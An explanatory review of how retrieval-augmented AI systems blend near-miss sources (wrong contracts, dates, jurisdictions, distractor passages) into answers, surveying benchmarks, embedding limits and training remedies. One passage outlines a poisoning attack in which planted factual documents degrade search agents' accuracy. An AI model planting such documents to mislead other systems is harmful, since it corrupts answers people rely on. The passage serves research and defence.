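# When AI systems blend near-miss sources into their answers

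## What counts as blending in a near-miss source?

Language models write answers from what they learned in training and from documents that a user or a search system supplies. Material from either source can come close to what a question needs and still be wrong for it. For example, a lawyer might ask about one company's contract and get an answer that quotes a real clause, perhaps exactly, from another company's contract with nearly the same wording.

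Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, recorded the first step of such a mistake, in which a search system retrieves the wrong source. The test question was whether the non-disclosure agreement of a company named Evelozcity allows the party that receives confidential information to independently develop something similar. Evelozcity's agreement has a clause on this, but the system returned only a heading from ROI Corporation's agreement. Reuter and colleagues tested search alone, so no model wrote an answer. Any answer based on that result would have relied on the wrong contract, and in their view lawyers need the right document behind an answer even when the answer is correct.

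### A working definition

A *near-miss source* resembles the right source in topic, wording or form but concerns the wrong entity, document, date, genre or jurisdiction. Blending happens when an AI system uses material from such a source in its output as if it fitted the request.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, give part of this idea a form precise enough to test. Every question has a scope, meaning the entity, time and place that fix its answer. Every supplied statement has a scope too, along with a value. The statement is true if the value is correct for the statement's own scope, and it is applicable if that scope matches the question's. Write s for the question's scope, s′ for a scope that differs from it in exactly one respect, and v(s) for the correct value at s. The right statement is then the pair ⟨s, v(s)⟩ and the near miss is ⟨s′, v(s′)⟩. Attaching the near miss's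 value to the question's scope gives a plain falsehood, ⟨s, v(s′)⟩. One of their items asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997:

| Statement | Date in the statement | Wage | True? | Fits the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | January 1, 1997 | $4.25 | yes | yes |
| Near miss | January 1, 1998 | $5.15 | yes | no |
| False | January 1, 1997 | $5.15 | no | yes |

A fact-checker who read the near-miss statement alone would find nothing wrong with it. The fault lies in the match between statement and question.

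The Nebraska item is a near miss of date, like last year's version of a rule. For entities, Wang and colleagues use two Ohio townships named Adams Township. At the 2010 census, the one in Clinton County had 2,091 people and the one in Coshocton County had 790. Their location items include minimum wages from the wrong state, which are near misses of jurisdiction. The ROI Corporation agreement is a near miss of document. Genre and register are harder to express as a scope and a value, but the pattern is the same when a system mistakes a satirical article for a news report or puts a modern phrase into a letter supposedly from 1750.

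Whether a source is a near miss depends on the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) describes a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A federal rule sets 30 days for ordinary civil appeals, but its next paragraph sets 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The 30-day paragraph is a near miss here, even though it is in the same document and jurisdiction as the right text. If the opponent had been a private company, the 30-day paragraph would have been the right place to start.

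### Where the problem stops

Inventing sources is the better-known failure. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and anyone who looked for them would have found nothing. According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), legal AI systems with a search step tend instead to cite real documents in anachronistic or incomplete ways. Looking up such a citation turns up a real document on the right topic, so the lookup doesn't reveal the error.

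Blending is not always easy to separate from invention, though, because an answer about something that doesn't exist can still contain facts about real things. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models handle drug names, includes a hand-labelled set of 70 answers in which models treated fictitious drugs as real. More than three quarters of these answers contained facts about real drugs. In 31.42% of the answers, every claim was traceable to some real drug, and another 47.14% mixed traceable claims with untraceable ones. The remaining 21.44% had no traceable claims.

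Plainly irrelevant material, such as a recipe that turns up in a search for wage rates, is noise rather than a near miss because it doesn't resemble the right source. Researchers reserve the term *hard distractor* for a passage that looks relevant, doesn't answer the question and tends to mislead the model. Many near-miss passages are hard distractors.

False documents are also a separate problem, and models respond to them differently. Wang and colleagues gave 959 multiple-choice items to six open-weight models and looked at the questions each model answered correctly without a document. When shown only the near-miss statement, the models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases; when shown only the false one, they did so in 75.4%. When the correct statement was also present, the rates were 0.9% and 21.0%. One model, OLMo-2-13B, raises the 29.3% average because it switched in 72.8%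 of cases; the other five average 20.6%. All six models are small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so the contrast between the two kinds of statement is more informative than the absolute rates.

Deliberate poisoning means that an attacker plants false or malicious documents in a collection. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a borderline case, in which the documents were planted as an attack but were of a kind that large collections already contain. Each document was entirely factual and supported the answer to a slightly rewritten version of a test question. Across 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the accuracy of search agents (models that run their own searches) fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at worst.

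### From question to answer

Much near-miss material enters through a search step. In the standard design, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design with a system that joined a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia.

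*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many variants developed since. A typical chain has five steps. The system used in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the scale at each step.

1. Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into short pieces, or *chunks*. Leung and colleagues used 128 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 25. Fixed-length cutting is fast, but it can separate a sentence from the name or heading that gives it its meaning.
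2. An embedding model turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
3. When a question comes in, the system embeds it in the same way, and the *retriever* fetches the closest chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Leung and colleagues kept the top eight chunks. Many systems also run a keyword search, which copes better with rare names and identifiers.
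4. A *reranker*, a slower model that works on the question and the candidate chunks together, reorders the candidates by relevance. In this system five of the eight survived.
5. The system puts the surviving chunks into the prompt next to the question, and the language model generates the answer.

The cosine calculation doesn't check whether a chunk concerns the right company or year, so a search can return the right sort of clause from the wrong document. Newer "agentic" systems let the model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues point out that the underlying stages are the same and only the control of them changes.

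At the last step, the model can draw on both its parametric knowledge and the context. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model learned in training and can state without being shown a document. It is named for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *context* is whatever text the prompt supplies. An instruction to answer only from the context does not remove the parametric knowledge, so a fluent answer can mix the two without showing which parts came from which. When the two disagree, researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*, a term that also covers disagreement between documents or within the model's own knowledge.

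### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search has gone. Suppose a collection of contracts holds five chunks relevant to the Evelozcity question, and the retriever returns ten chunks. Four of the ten are relevant, and the other six are lookalikes from other companies' agreements. *Precision* is the share of returned chunks that are relevant, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of relevant chunks that the search returned, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

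Suppose a reranker then keeps five of the ten chunks. If it keeps all four right chunks and one lookalike, precision rises to 80% and recall stays the same. If it keeps one right chunk and four lookalikes, both fall to 20%. Tang and colleagues describe this as the normal arrangement, in which the retriever fetches broadly for recall and the reranker then filters for precision. Reuter and colleagues apply the same two measures to characters of text instead of whole chunks, so a long chunk with one useful sentence scores badly on precision.

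A near-miss document has to get past the reranker before it can be blended in, so low precision is the obvious danger. Low recall makes it worse. In the test by Wang and colleagues, near-miss statements did most of their damage when the right statement was missing.

### Sixteen kinds of error

Leung and colleagues sorted their system's failures by the stage that caused them. They excluded adversarial inputs and faults in the collection, leaving only ordinary malfunctions. The counts below come from 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine, of which the system got 832 wrong.

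| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | E1 Overchunking | Chunks too small to make sense alone | 0 |
| | E2 Underchunking | Chunks so large that they mix topics | 32 |
| | E3 Context mismatch | A cut separates text from what explains it | 207 |
| Retrieval | E4 Missed retrieval | The search misses relevant chunks | 229 |
| | E5 Low relevance | Chunks only loosely related to the question | 33 |
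| | E6 Semantic drift | Keywords match but the intent does not | 0 |
| Reranking | E7 Low recall | The reranker drops chunks the answer needs | 53 |
| | E8 Low precision | Irrelevant chunks rank high and reach the model | 6 |
| Generation | E9 Abstention failure | An answer where the model should have declined | 6 |
| | E10 Fabricated content | Claims with no support anywhere | 34 |
| | E11 Parametric overreliance | Trained knowledge displaces the documents | 4 |
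| | E12 Incomplete answer | Correct, but without critical details | 17 |
| | E13 Misinterpretation | The answer misuses the retrieved content | 178 |
| | E14 Contextual misalignment | True and related, but off the question | 14 |
| | E15 Chronological inconsistency | Wrong order of events, or confused periods | 3 |
| | E16 Numerical error | Wrong figures or calculations | 16 |

Four of these types can be cases of blending, and misinterpretation is the clearest. One question asked what sentences two defendants, Q. Ruiz and M. Ward, had received from two different courts. Ward got four years and Ruiz got five. The system gave Ward's sentence correctly, then added that Ruiz had the right to appeal "this judgment" within 30 days. It treated the two cases as one and left out Ruiz's sentence.

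When reranking precision is low, the near miss enters at an earlier stage. Asked where a company called Retail Emporium is listed, the system answered with the New York Stock Exchange. The documents did not contain the answer, but highly ranked chunks about something else mentioned New York. In parametric overreliance, the unsupported material comes from the model's training. In one case, the system used general financial knowledge to calculate a firm's total liabilities as $85 million, adding and subtracting an acquisition, a financing round and other sums, although the documents gave no basis for a total.

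Chronological inconsistency is a weaker fit. In Leung and colleagues' example, the system dated one company's change of directors to October 2021 when it had happened in September, and then treated December 2021 as earlier than October. The wrong date would count as blending if the system had taken it from a neighbouring event, but getting the order of the months wrong is only a reasoning error.

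Together the four types make up 191 of the 832 errors, or 23%, against 4% for fabricated content. The 23% could be too high, because some misinterpretations are misreadings of the right passage, or too low, because some of the 229 missed retrievals will have left a similar passage in place of the right one. A language model also classified the errors, and it matched human annotators on the error type only 40.3% of the time. The generator was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of improving the search may be a more durable result. When Leung and colleagues changed the chunking and passed more chunks through, total errors fell from 832 to 534, but misinterpretations fell only from 178 to 164, which suggests that better search did little to stop the model from muddling passages it already had.

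### One problem, many names

The literature has no agreed term for any of this. Wang and colleagues write of "out-of-scope context", and Taranukhin and Shwartz of "near-miss authority". Magesh, Surani and colleagues use "inapplicable authority" in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). In one of their examples, a commercial legal research tool answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. Reuter and colleagues call the wrong-contract problem "document-level retrieval mismatch". Zhang and colleagues call search agents' misuse of true evidence "lazy grounding", and *What's in a Name?* uses "cross-drug factual conflation" for the transfer of one drug's properties to another.

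These terms are not interchangeable, because some describe the source, some the search result and some the finished answer. A high rate of one need not mean a high rate of the next. For example, a retriever can fetch the wrong contract and the model can still decline to answer from it.

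## Why do search systems return similar text from the wrong document?

The similarity between a question's embedding and a chunk's depends mostly on topic and wording. A company's name, a year or the word "not" can determine whether a chunk is the right one, but each is a small part of the text and changes the similarity score only a little. In a collection of near-identical documents, such as standard contracts or successive versions of a rule, these small differences in score determine which document ranks first.

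### How a party's name gets lost

Developers typically train embedding models on questions paired with relevant passages, so that each question lands near its own passage and further from the rest. For a question's embedding q and a chunk's embedding c, the cosine similarity is:

cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_d c_d) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here d, the *dimension*, is the number of entries in each list, and ‖q‖, the length of q, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

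Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have non-disclosure agreements that differ only in the company's name, and someone asks whether Alder's agreement allows independent development. In this simplified example, each embedding has four entries, which stand for confidentiality, independent development, the name Alder and the name Birch. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has such a clear meaning. The question's embedding is (5, 5, 1, 0) and that of Alder's clause is (5, 4, 1, 0). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 25 + 20 + 1 = 46. Their lengths are √51 and √42, so the cosine is 46 / (√51 × √42), or about 0.994.

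| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's clause, name included | (5, 4, 1, 0) | 0.994 |
| Birch's clause, name included | (5, 4, 0, 1) | 0.972 |
| Either clause, no name | (5, 4, 0, 0) | 0.984 |
| Birch's clause, no name, worded more like the question | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 0.990 |

With the names included, Alder's clause scores only 0.022 higher than Birch's. But contracts usually name the parties once, at the top, and then refer to "the Recipient" or "the Disclosing Party". When chunking separates the clause from the opening paragraph, the two chunks are identical and both score 0.984. In the last row, Birch's clause is worded more like the question, and the wrong contract ranks first. A collection of several hundred contracts probably contains a clause like that from some other company. Chunking also separates a report's later text from the year in its title.

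The Evelozcity agreement fits this pattern. The clause that answers the question covers information "independently developed by or for the Recipient", but it doesn't include Evelozcity's name, which is in the opening paragraph. A separate sentence above the clause explains that the items below it are exceptions to the duty of confidentiality. A chunk that contains only the clause is therefore missing both the company's name and the fact that the clause is an exception.

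### How often the document is wrong

Reuter and colleagues define *document-level retrieval mismatch* as the share of the top k retrieved chunks that don't come from the document containing the correct text. If a search for text in one contract returns eight chunks and six come from other contracts, the mismatch is 75%.

They measured it on LegalBench-RAG, a legal search benchmark with four datasets:

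- CUAD, general contracts
- MAUD, merger agreements
- ContractNLI, non-disclosure agreements
- PrivacyQA, privacy policies of mobile apps

Reuter and colleagues' baseline system cut documents into 500-character chunks without overlap and ranked them by cosine similarity. On the non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, more than 95% of the chunks it retrieved came from the wrong document. Retrievers still often chose the wrong document when the team changed the embedding model or the search design. The team's legal experts suspect that non-disclosure agreements are the hardest case because they are boilerplate apart from a few details such as names and dates.

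A search with a 95% mismatch may still find the right clause every time, because the right chunk could rank first in a list of 20 while the other 19 come from other documents. Short documents also raise the figure when k is large. An agreement of 10,000 characters yields only 20 chunks of this size, so a search that returns 64 chunks has a mismatch of at least 69% however well it works. Still, a language model that receives 19 lookalike clauses for every right one has many near misses to draw on.

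### Putting the document's identity back

Reuter and colleagues tested a remedy called *summary-augmented chunking*, which restores some of the information lost when a document is cut into chunks. A language model (GPT-4o mini in their tests) writes a summary of each document, about 150 characters long, and the system puts that summary in front of every chunk from the document before embedding it. Evelozcity's summary described a non-disclosure agreement between Evelozcity and a recipient, protecting information shared at a meeting. In the toy example, adding summaries moves Alder's clause from the third row of the table back to the first. The method requires one extra model call per document.

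Mismatch fell by about half across a wide range of settings, and character-level precision and recall rose. For the Evelozcity question, the system now found the right item in the right agreement but missed the sentence that marks the item as an exception. Its precision was 97% and its recall was 50%.

In the best configuration, 19.3% of chunks still came from the wrong document, averaged over the four datasets and over searches returning between 1 and 64 chunks. Precision was 11.0% and recall was 41.8%. This mismatch rate remained highest for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. It was 35.0% with 800-character chunks and the same 150-character summary, and doubling the summary's length reduced it to 29.7%. This is probably because the summary and chunk share one embedding, so a short summary has less influence when the chunk is long. With shorter chunks, though, doubling the summary's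 length slightly increased mismatch.

Reuter and colleagues expected legal expertise to improve the results. With two legal experts, they wrote a longer prompt instructing the model to identify the type of document and then extract the details that distinguished it from others of that type, such as the parties, the definition of confidential information, the duration and the governing law. Lawyers judged the resulting summaries more informative, but the generic summaries gave better precision and recall except in a few settings, such as with larger chunks.

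The Evelozcity question shows one way this can happen. With the expert summary, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening boilerplate instead of the clause. Every chunk of a document carries the same summary, so it can help the search choose between documents but not between passages within one, and a dense summary may outweigh the chunk's own content. Reuter and colleagues suggest two other explanations, neither of which they tested. Highly specific summaries may suit only a narrow range of questions, or a small embedding model may compress so much detail poorly into one list of numbers.

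### Larger collections, more lookalikes

Adding documents to a collection makes the problem worse, even if the existing ones don't change. Suppose each irrelevant chunk has a 1 in 10,000 chance of outscoring the right one. With 1,000 irrelevant chunks, the right one will usually still rank first, but with a million, about 100 will rank above it.

Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, call this "vector search dilution". They first noticed it in a system that the Wyoming Department of Transportation was already using. When they enlarged the collection from 54 to 1,128 documents in a controlled experiment, the precision of the top ten results fell by 63% and recall of the document with the answer fell by 23%. Precision fell more than recall, so the answer often stayed in the results but with more wrong material around it. They found similar patterns in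 the documents of six other transportation departments.

Unrelated documents can have the same effect. When S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added a million general web passages to SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20% (*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*).

### Does embedding search miss negation?

A passage that denies a claim shares nearly all its words with one that affirms it, so their embeddings may be close together. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues at GE HealthCare encountered this problem while building a system for a biomedical search competition (*Negation is Not Semantic*, 2026). The system had to find papers that support a given sentence from a medical answer and papers that contradict it.

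They developed the system on 188 claims from SciFact, 124 with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. The score is the mean reciprocal rank. Each claim gets 1 if the first result is right, 1/2 if the first right result is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and these values are averaged over all claims.

| System | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
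| Keyword and embedding search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embedding search with 25 negated versions of each query | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embedding search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The abstract attributes the score of 0.023 to "Semantic Collapse", meaning that embeddings can't distinguish a negated statement from a positive one. The table is weak evidence for that, because embedding search did slightly better than keyword search when both used a filter that keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". Without the filter, adding embeddings to keyword search raised the score for contradictions. The filter probably accounts for most of the improvement, although the filtered systems also started from a larger pool of candidates.

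Sahoo and colleagues attribute the 0.023 partly to the formula that ranked the candidates. One claim in their appendix links the protein ALDH1 to better breast cancer outcomes, but a paper the search found links it to poor prognosis. A classifier compared the two texts in both directions and gave a 99% probability of contradiction one way and a 100% probability of agreement the other. The formula averaged these results, which cancelled out most of the signal.

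The safer conclusion is that ranking by topic, whether through words or embeddings, doesn't separate agreement from disagreement, so a later step has to. Fixed phrases are of limited help because they don't cover every way of expressing a negation. In the competition itself, which drew on about 30 million PubMed papers, human assessors accepted only 5% of the final system's contradicting citations under the strict standard. Three of the eight systems they assessed found no acceptable contradictions.

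### Is one vector per text too little?

The failures so far could be faults of particular models or particular ways of cutting text. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that there is also a mathematical limit. Take a collection of n documents, and require that for every possible group of k documents some question exists whose top k results are exactly that group. Require also that each member of the group outscore every outsider by at least 2γ, a safety margin against noise. Then the dimension d must satisfy

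d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k documents. The proof counts how many question vectors fit into the space. Each group needs its own question vector, and the margin forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

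With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs and 425 for groups of 100. For groups of 1,000 it is 3,296, not far below the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings used in research. The bound is therefore a minor constraint on a system that needs two or three right documents, but a much greater one on a system that must return arbitrary large groups.

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a test with very simple language. It has 50,000 short profiles describing what people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Exactly two people fit each question, and the questions cover nearly every pair from a set of 46 people. Embedding models did badly. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the work, reports that the share of right documents appearing in the first 100 results (*recall@100*) was 19% for Promptriever, 16% for GritLM and about 10% for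 Google's Gemini Embeddings.

These scores are real, but several replies dispute the explanation. S and colleagues point out that 2k + 1 dimensions, or five for LIMIT, are enough to represent which documents answer which questions. That count allows arbitrarily small margins, however, and Weller and colleagues object that the construction generally needs infinite precision. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) answer this objection in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* by proving that the largest possible margin is nearly attainable in a dimension proportional to k log n. When k is small, going from a million documents to a billion raises the required dimension by only about half. In *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues also reject too few dimensions as the cause. Simple embeddings that they fitted directly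 to LIMIT beat the large models' published scores.

Similar attributes cause some of the errors, since a search for people who like iced tea can return people who like black tea. But when S and colleagues removed such pairs and used only single-token attributes, recall in the top ten rose only from about 1% to 3%. Training on LIMIT-style data raised it to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% after training, but their training questions used different attributes from the test. S and colleagues split the same data at random, which probably made their test easier. The models S and colleagues trained also lost more than 40% of their recall on MS MARCO, a standard web search test.

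The most informative reply may be *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), because it goes beyond LIMIT to 20 datasets, most of them built from realistic questions. Wikum and colleagues kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated, for each question, a vector that would rank the right documents at the top. These vectors reached a recall of 95% or more on nearly all the datasets, while the vectors that embedding models produced for the questions rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. The calculation used the correct answers, so the 95% is a ceiling that no working search system has reached. Still, the result suggests that the document vectors are usually in usable positions and that the models put the question vectors in the wrong place.

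Training didn't close this gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, a trained version of the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall of 98% on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues also prove that a small, perfect question encoder exists for one artificial task. However, any method that learns only from aggregate statistics of the training data would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance on it. They acknowledge that the task is contrived, so real search systems may not face this barrier.

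An alternative is to keep one vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. The system matches each token of the question with its closest token in the document and adds up the scores, so a rare word can match its exact counterpart. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a trained model of this kind reached 99.8% recall on new LIMIT questions, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that the gap between the two designs can be exponential for some patterns of relevance. However, keeping a vector for each token makes scoring slower and takes more storage, which grows with the length of the text. *NeoMME* (2026) also cautions that such proofs and synthetic tests don't establish an advantage on every task.

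### What keyword search and rerankers can fix

Many systems add keyword search to embedding search, usually with BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This largely removes the LIMIT problem, where BM25 scores close to perfect. It also helps with names and identifiers for the same reason, but only if they appear in the chunk. If a clause refers to a company only as "the Recipient", keyword search has no company name to match.

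Keyword search can also fail when the wording changes. Weller and colleagues replaced the attributes in the 46-person version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, which left BM25 behind the embedding models. Combining keyword and embedding search doesn't remove dilution either, since the Wyoming system already used both.

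Reuter and colleagues added BM25 keyword matching to their search of summary-augmented legal chunks and varied its weight. At a weight of 75%, mismatch fell from 19.3% to 18.2%, but precision fell from 11.0% to 8.2% and recall from 41.8% to 36.6%. They attribute this trade-off to the summaries being full of names, which keyword matching handles well, while the clauses share few words with the questions. A weight of 25% made little difference to any of the three measures.

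A reranker processes the question and the chunk together, so it doesn't have to compress each into a single vector first. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from 2025, all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found less than 60% of the right profiles in its top two results. A reranker can also account for a "not" that barely changed the cosine similarity, though it may instead move a misleading passage up the ranking.

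But a reranker can only reorder the chunks the first search returned. On the full version of LIMIT, where recall@100 is below 20%, more than four-fifths of the right documents would never reach a reranker given 100 candidates. A reranker also can't recover a name that chunking removed. If Alder's clause and Birch's clause arrive as identical text with no title or summary, even a perfect reader has no basis for choosing between them.

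## How much does a similar but wrong passage damage an answer?

A search often returns the right passage together with several similar but wrong ones, and the language model has to tell them apart. To measure the damage, researchers add wrong passages to the prompt and count how many more questions the model gets wrong. The results range from no measurable loss to a drop of about 50 points, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong passages, how much other text surrounded them and which model they tested.

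### A score for distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to score how strongly a single passage misleads a model. They give the model a question and one passage that doesn't contain the answer, and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't answer the question. For a question q and a passage p, the *distracting effect* is:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

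Here P is the probability that the model abstains. If it would abstain 95% of the time, the distracting effect is 0.05. The calculation takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt and give the probability that its reply would start with the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", without writing an answer.

One test question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The right answer is April 2005. A search also returned a passage about a later English dub, which the channel began showing on September 29, 2007. This near miss had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models in the study. When Llama-3.2-3B received it along with the passage containing the right date, the model answered September 29, 2007.

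A model that knows the answer from training may give it instead of abstaining, and the score counts this as distraction even if the passage had no influence. Amiraz and colleagues reason that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so they use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question. One model, Falcon-3-3B, often ignored the instruction to abstain, so almost every passage looked highly distracting.

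### Finding and writing distractors

Amiraz and colleagues collected wrong passages for 4,700 questions from four benchmarks. Some came from an ordinary embedding search of Wikipedia, with or without a reranker. Others came from a search that subtracts the embedding of the correct answer from that of the question, which favours passages close to the question but far from its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, in four types:

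| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Covers a neighbouring subject | The birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son, for a question about Lincoln's own |
| Hypothetical | Describes a situation in which the answer would differ | Fifth-anniversary hunting trips in ancient Rome, for a question about the traditional gift |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | It is a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
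| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer as a possibility | The pyramids may have been built with a sloping embankment |

A separate model filtered out passages that contained or implied the right answer.

Of the written types, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. The result for related-topic passages is slightly surprising, because a fact about Lincoln's son is a typical near miss. It may distract less because it clearly names a different person, whereas the *One Piece* passage is about the same series on the same channel. The evidence on negation is mixed. *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a study of when models should abstain, found that negated passages often did less harm than passages that contradicted the right answer.

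Ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other single method, although one of the other methods did so on about 48% of questions. Wrong passages near the top of the search results were also more distracting than those further down, and reranking increased the effect among the top five. A wrong passage ranks that high only if both the retriever and the reranker score it as relevant, so the language model is likely to treat it as relevant too. Rerankers also move right passages up, so these results don't mean that they make answers worse overall.

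Highly distracting passages are common in ordinary search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found at least one in the top ten results for more than 60% of questions across three benchmarks (*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*).

The seven models also tended to be misled by the same passages, so asking a second model to check the first may not catch the error. But in every model family, the 3-billion-parameter version was easier to distract than the larger ones. One invented passage, which wrongly linked the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*, had a distracting effect of 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

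### The cost when the right passage is there

Amiraz and colleagues measured the distracting effect by giving a model only the wrong passage. They next put a wrong passage beside the gold passage, using questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches. They called a wrong passage "hard" if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and "weak" if it was below 0.2. They tested both orders of the two passages and averaged the results.

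| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered scores by roughly 6 to 11 points, and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. Even the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a single hard distractor.

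These figures come from passages that the researchers chose because models had failed to reject them, so a typical wrong search result probably does less damage. In the test by Wang and colleagues, near-miss statements did very little damage when the right statement was also present, but each one included the date, place or entity it applied to, which made the mismatch easier to notice. Accuracy scores also don't show where a wrong answer came from, so some of the drop may be due to general confusion rather than blending.

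### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also tested whether practice with hard distractors makes a model more resistant. They fine-tuned two Llama models, meaning that they trained them further, on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results and another used reranked results. In the third, half of the questions came with a right passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half came with five distracting passages and no right one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from Natural Questions:

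| Training set | Right passage present | Right passage absent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Reranked results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Across two models and four benchmarks, training on hard distractors gave the best overall score in seven of eight cases. The largest gain over the next best option was 7.6 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on the WebQA benchmark.

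Most of the improvement came from questions without a right passage. The prompt in this experiment didn't offer the option to abstain, so a model could generally get these questions right only by ignoring the passages and answering from what it learned in training. That is useful for trivia but not for questions about a private contract, which the model can't know from training. If the contract is missing, the model should decline to answer.

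When the right passage was present, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on hard distractors scored 3.4 points lower on Natural Questions than the one trained on reranked results, and 3.9 points lower on PopQA, a benchmark about less famous subjects. It still did better than the model with no extra training. These scores also depend on the mix of test prompts, a third of which contained the same kind of hard distractors as the training set. On ordinary search results from Natural Questions, the model trained on hard distractors scored 51.8%, compared with 54.9% for the model trained on ordinary results.

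### Is it the topic or the length?

Adding a similar passage also makes the prompt longer, and extra length can reduce accuracy by itself. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by testing each of 270 human-written questions about 85 long documents under five conditions: the right document alone, with two or four similar documents, and with two or four random ones.

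The similar documents came from searches on the same topic. A language model removed candidates that seemed to contain the answer, and people checked the rest. The random documents had been chosen as similar documents for other questions. Both kinds therefore had the same range of lengths, 10 to 40 pages, and differed mainly in how close they were to the question's topic.

| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
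|---|---|---|---|
| Right document alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With two similar | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| With two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With four similar | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| With four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

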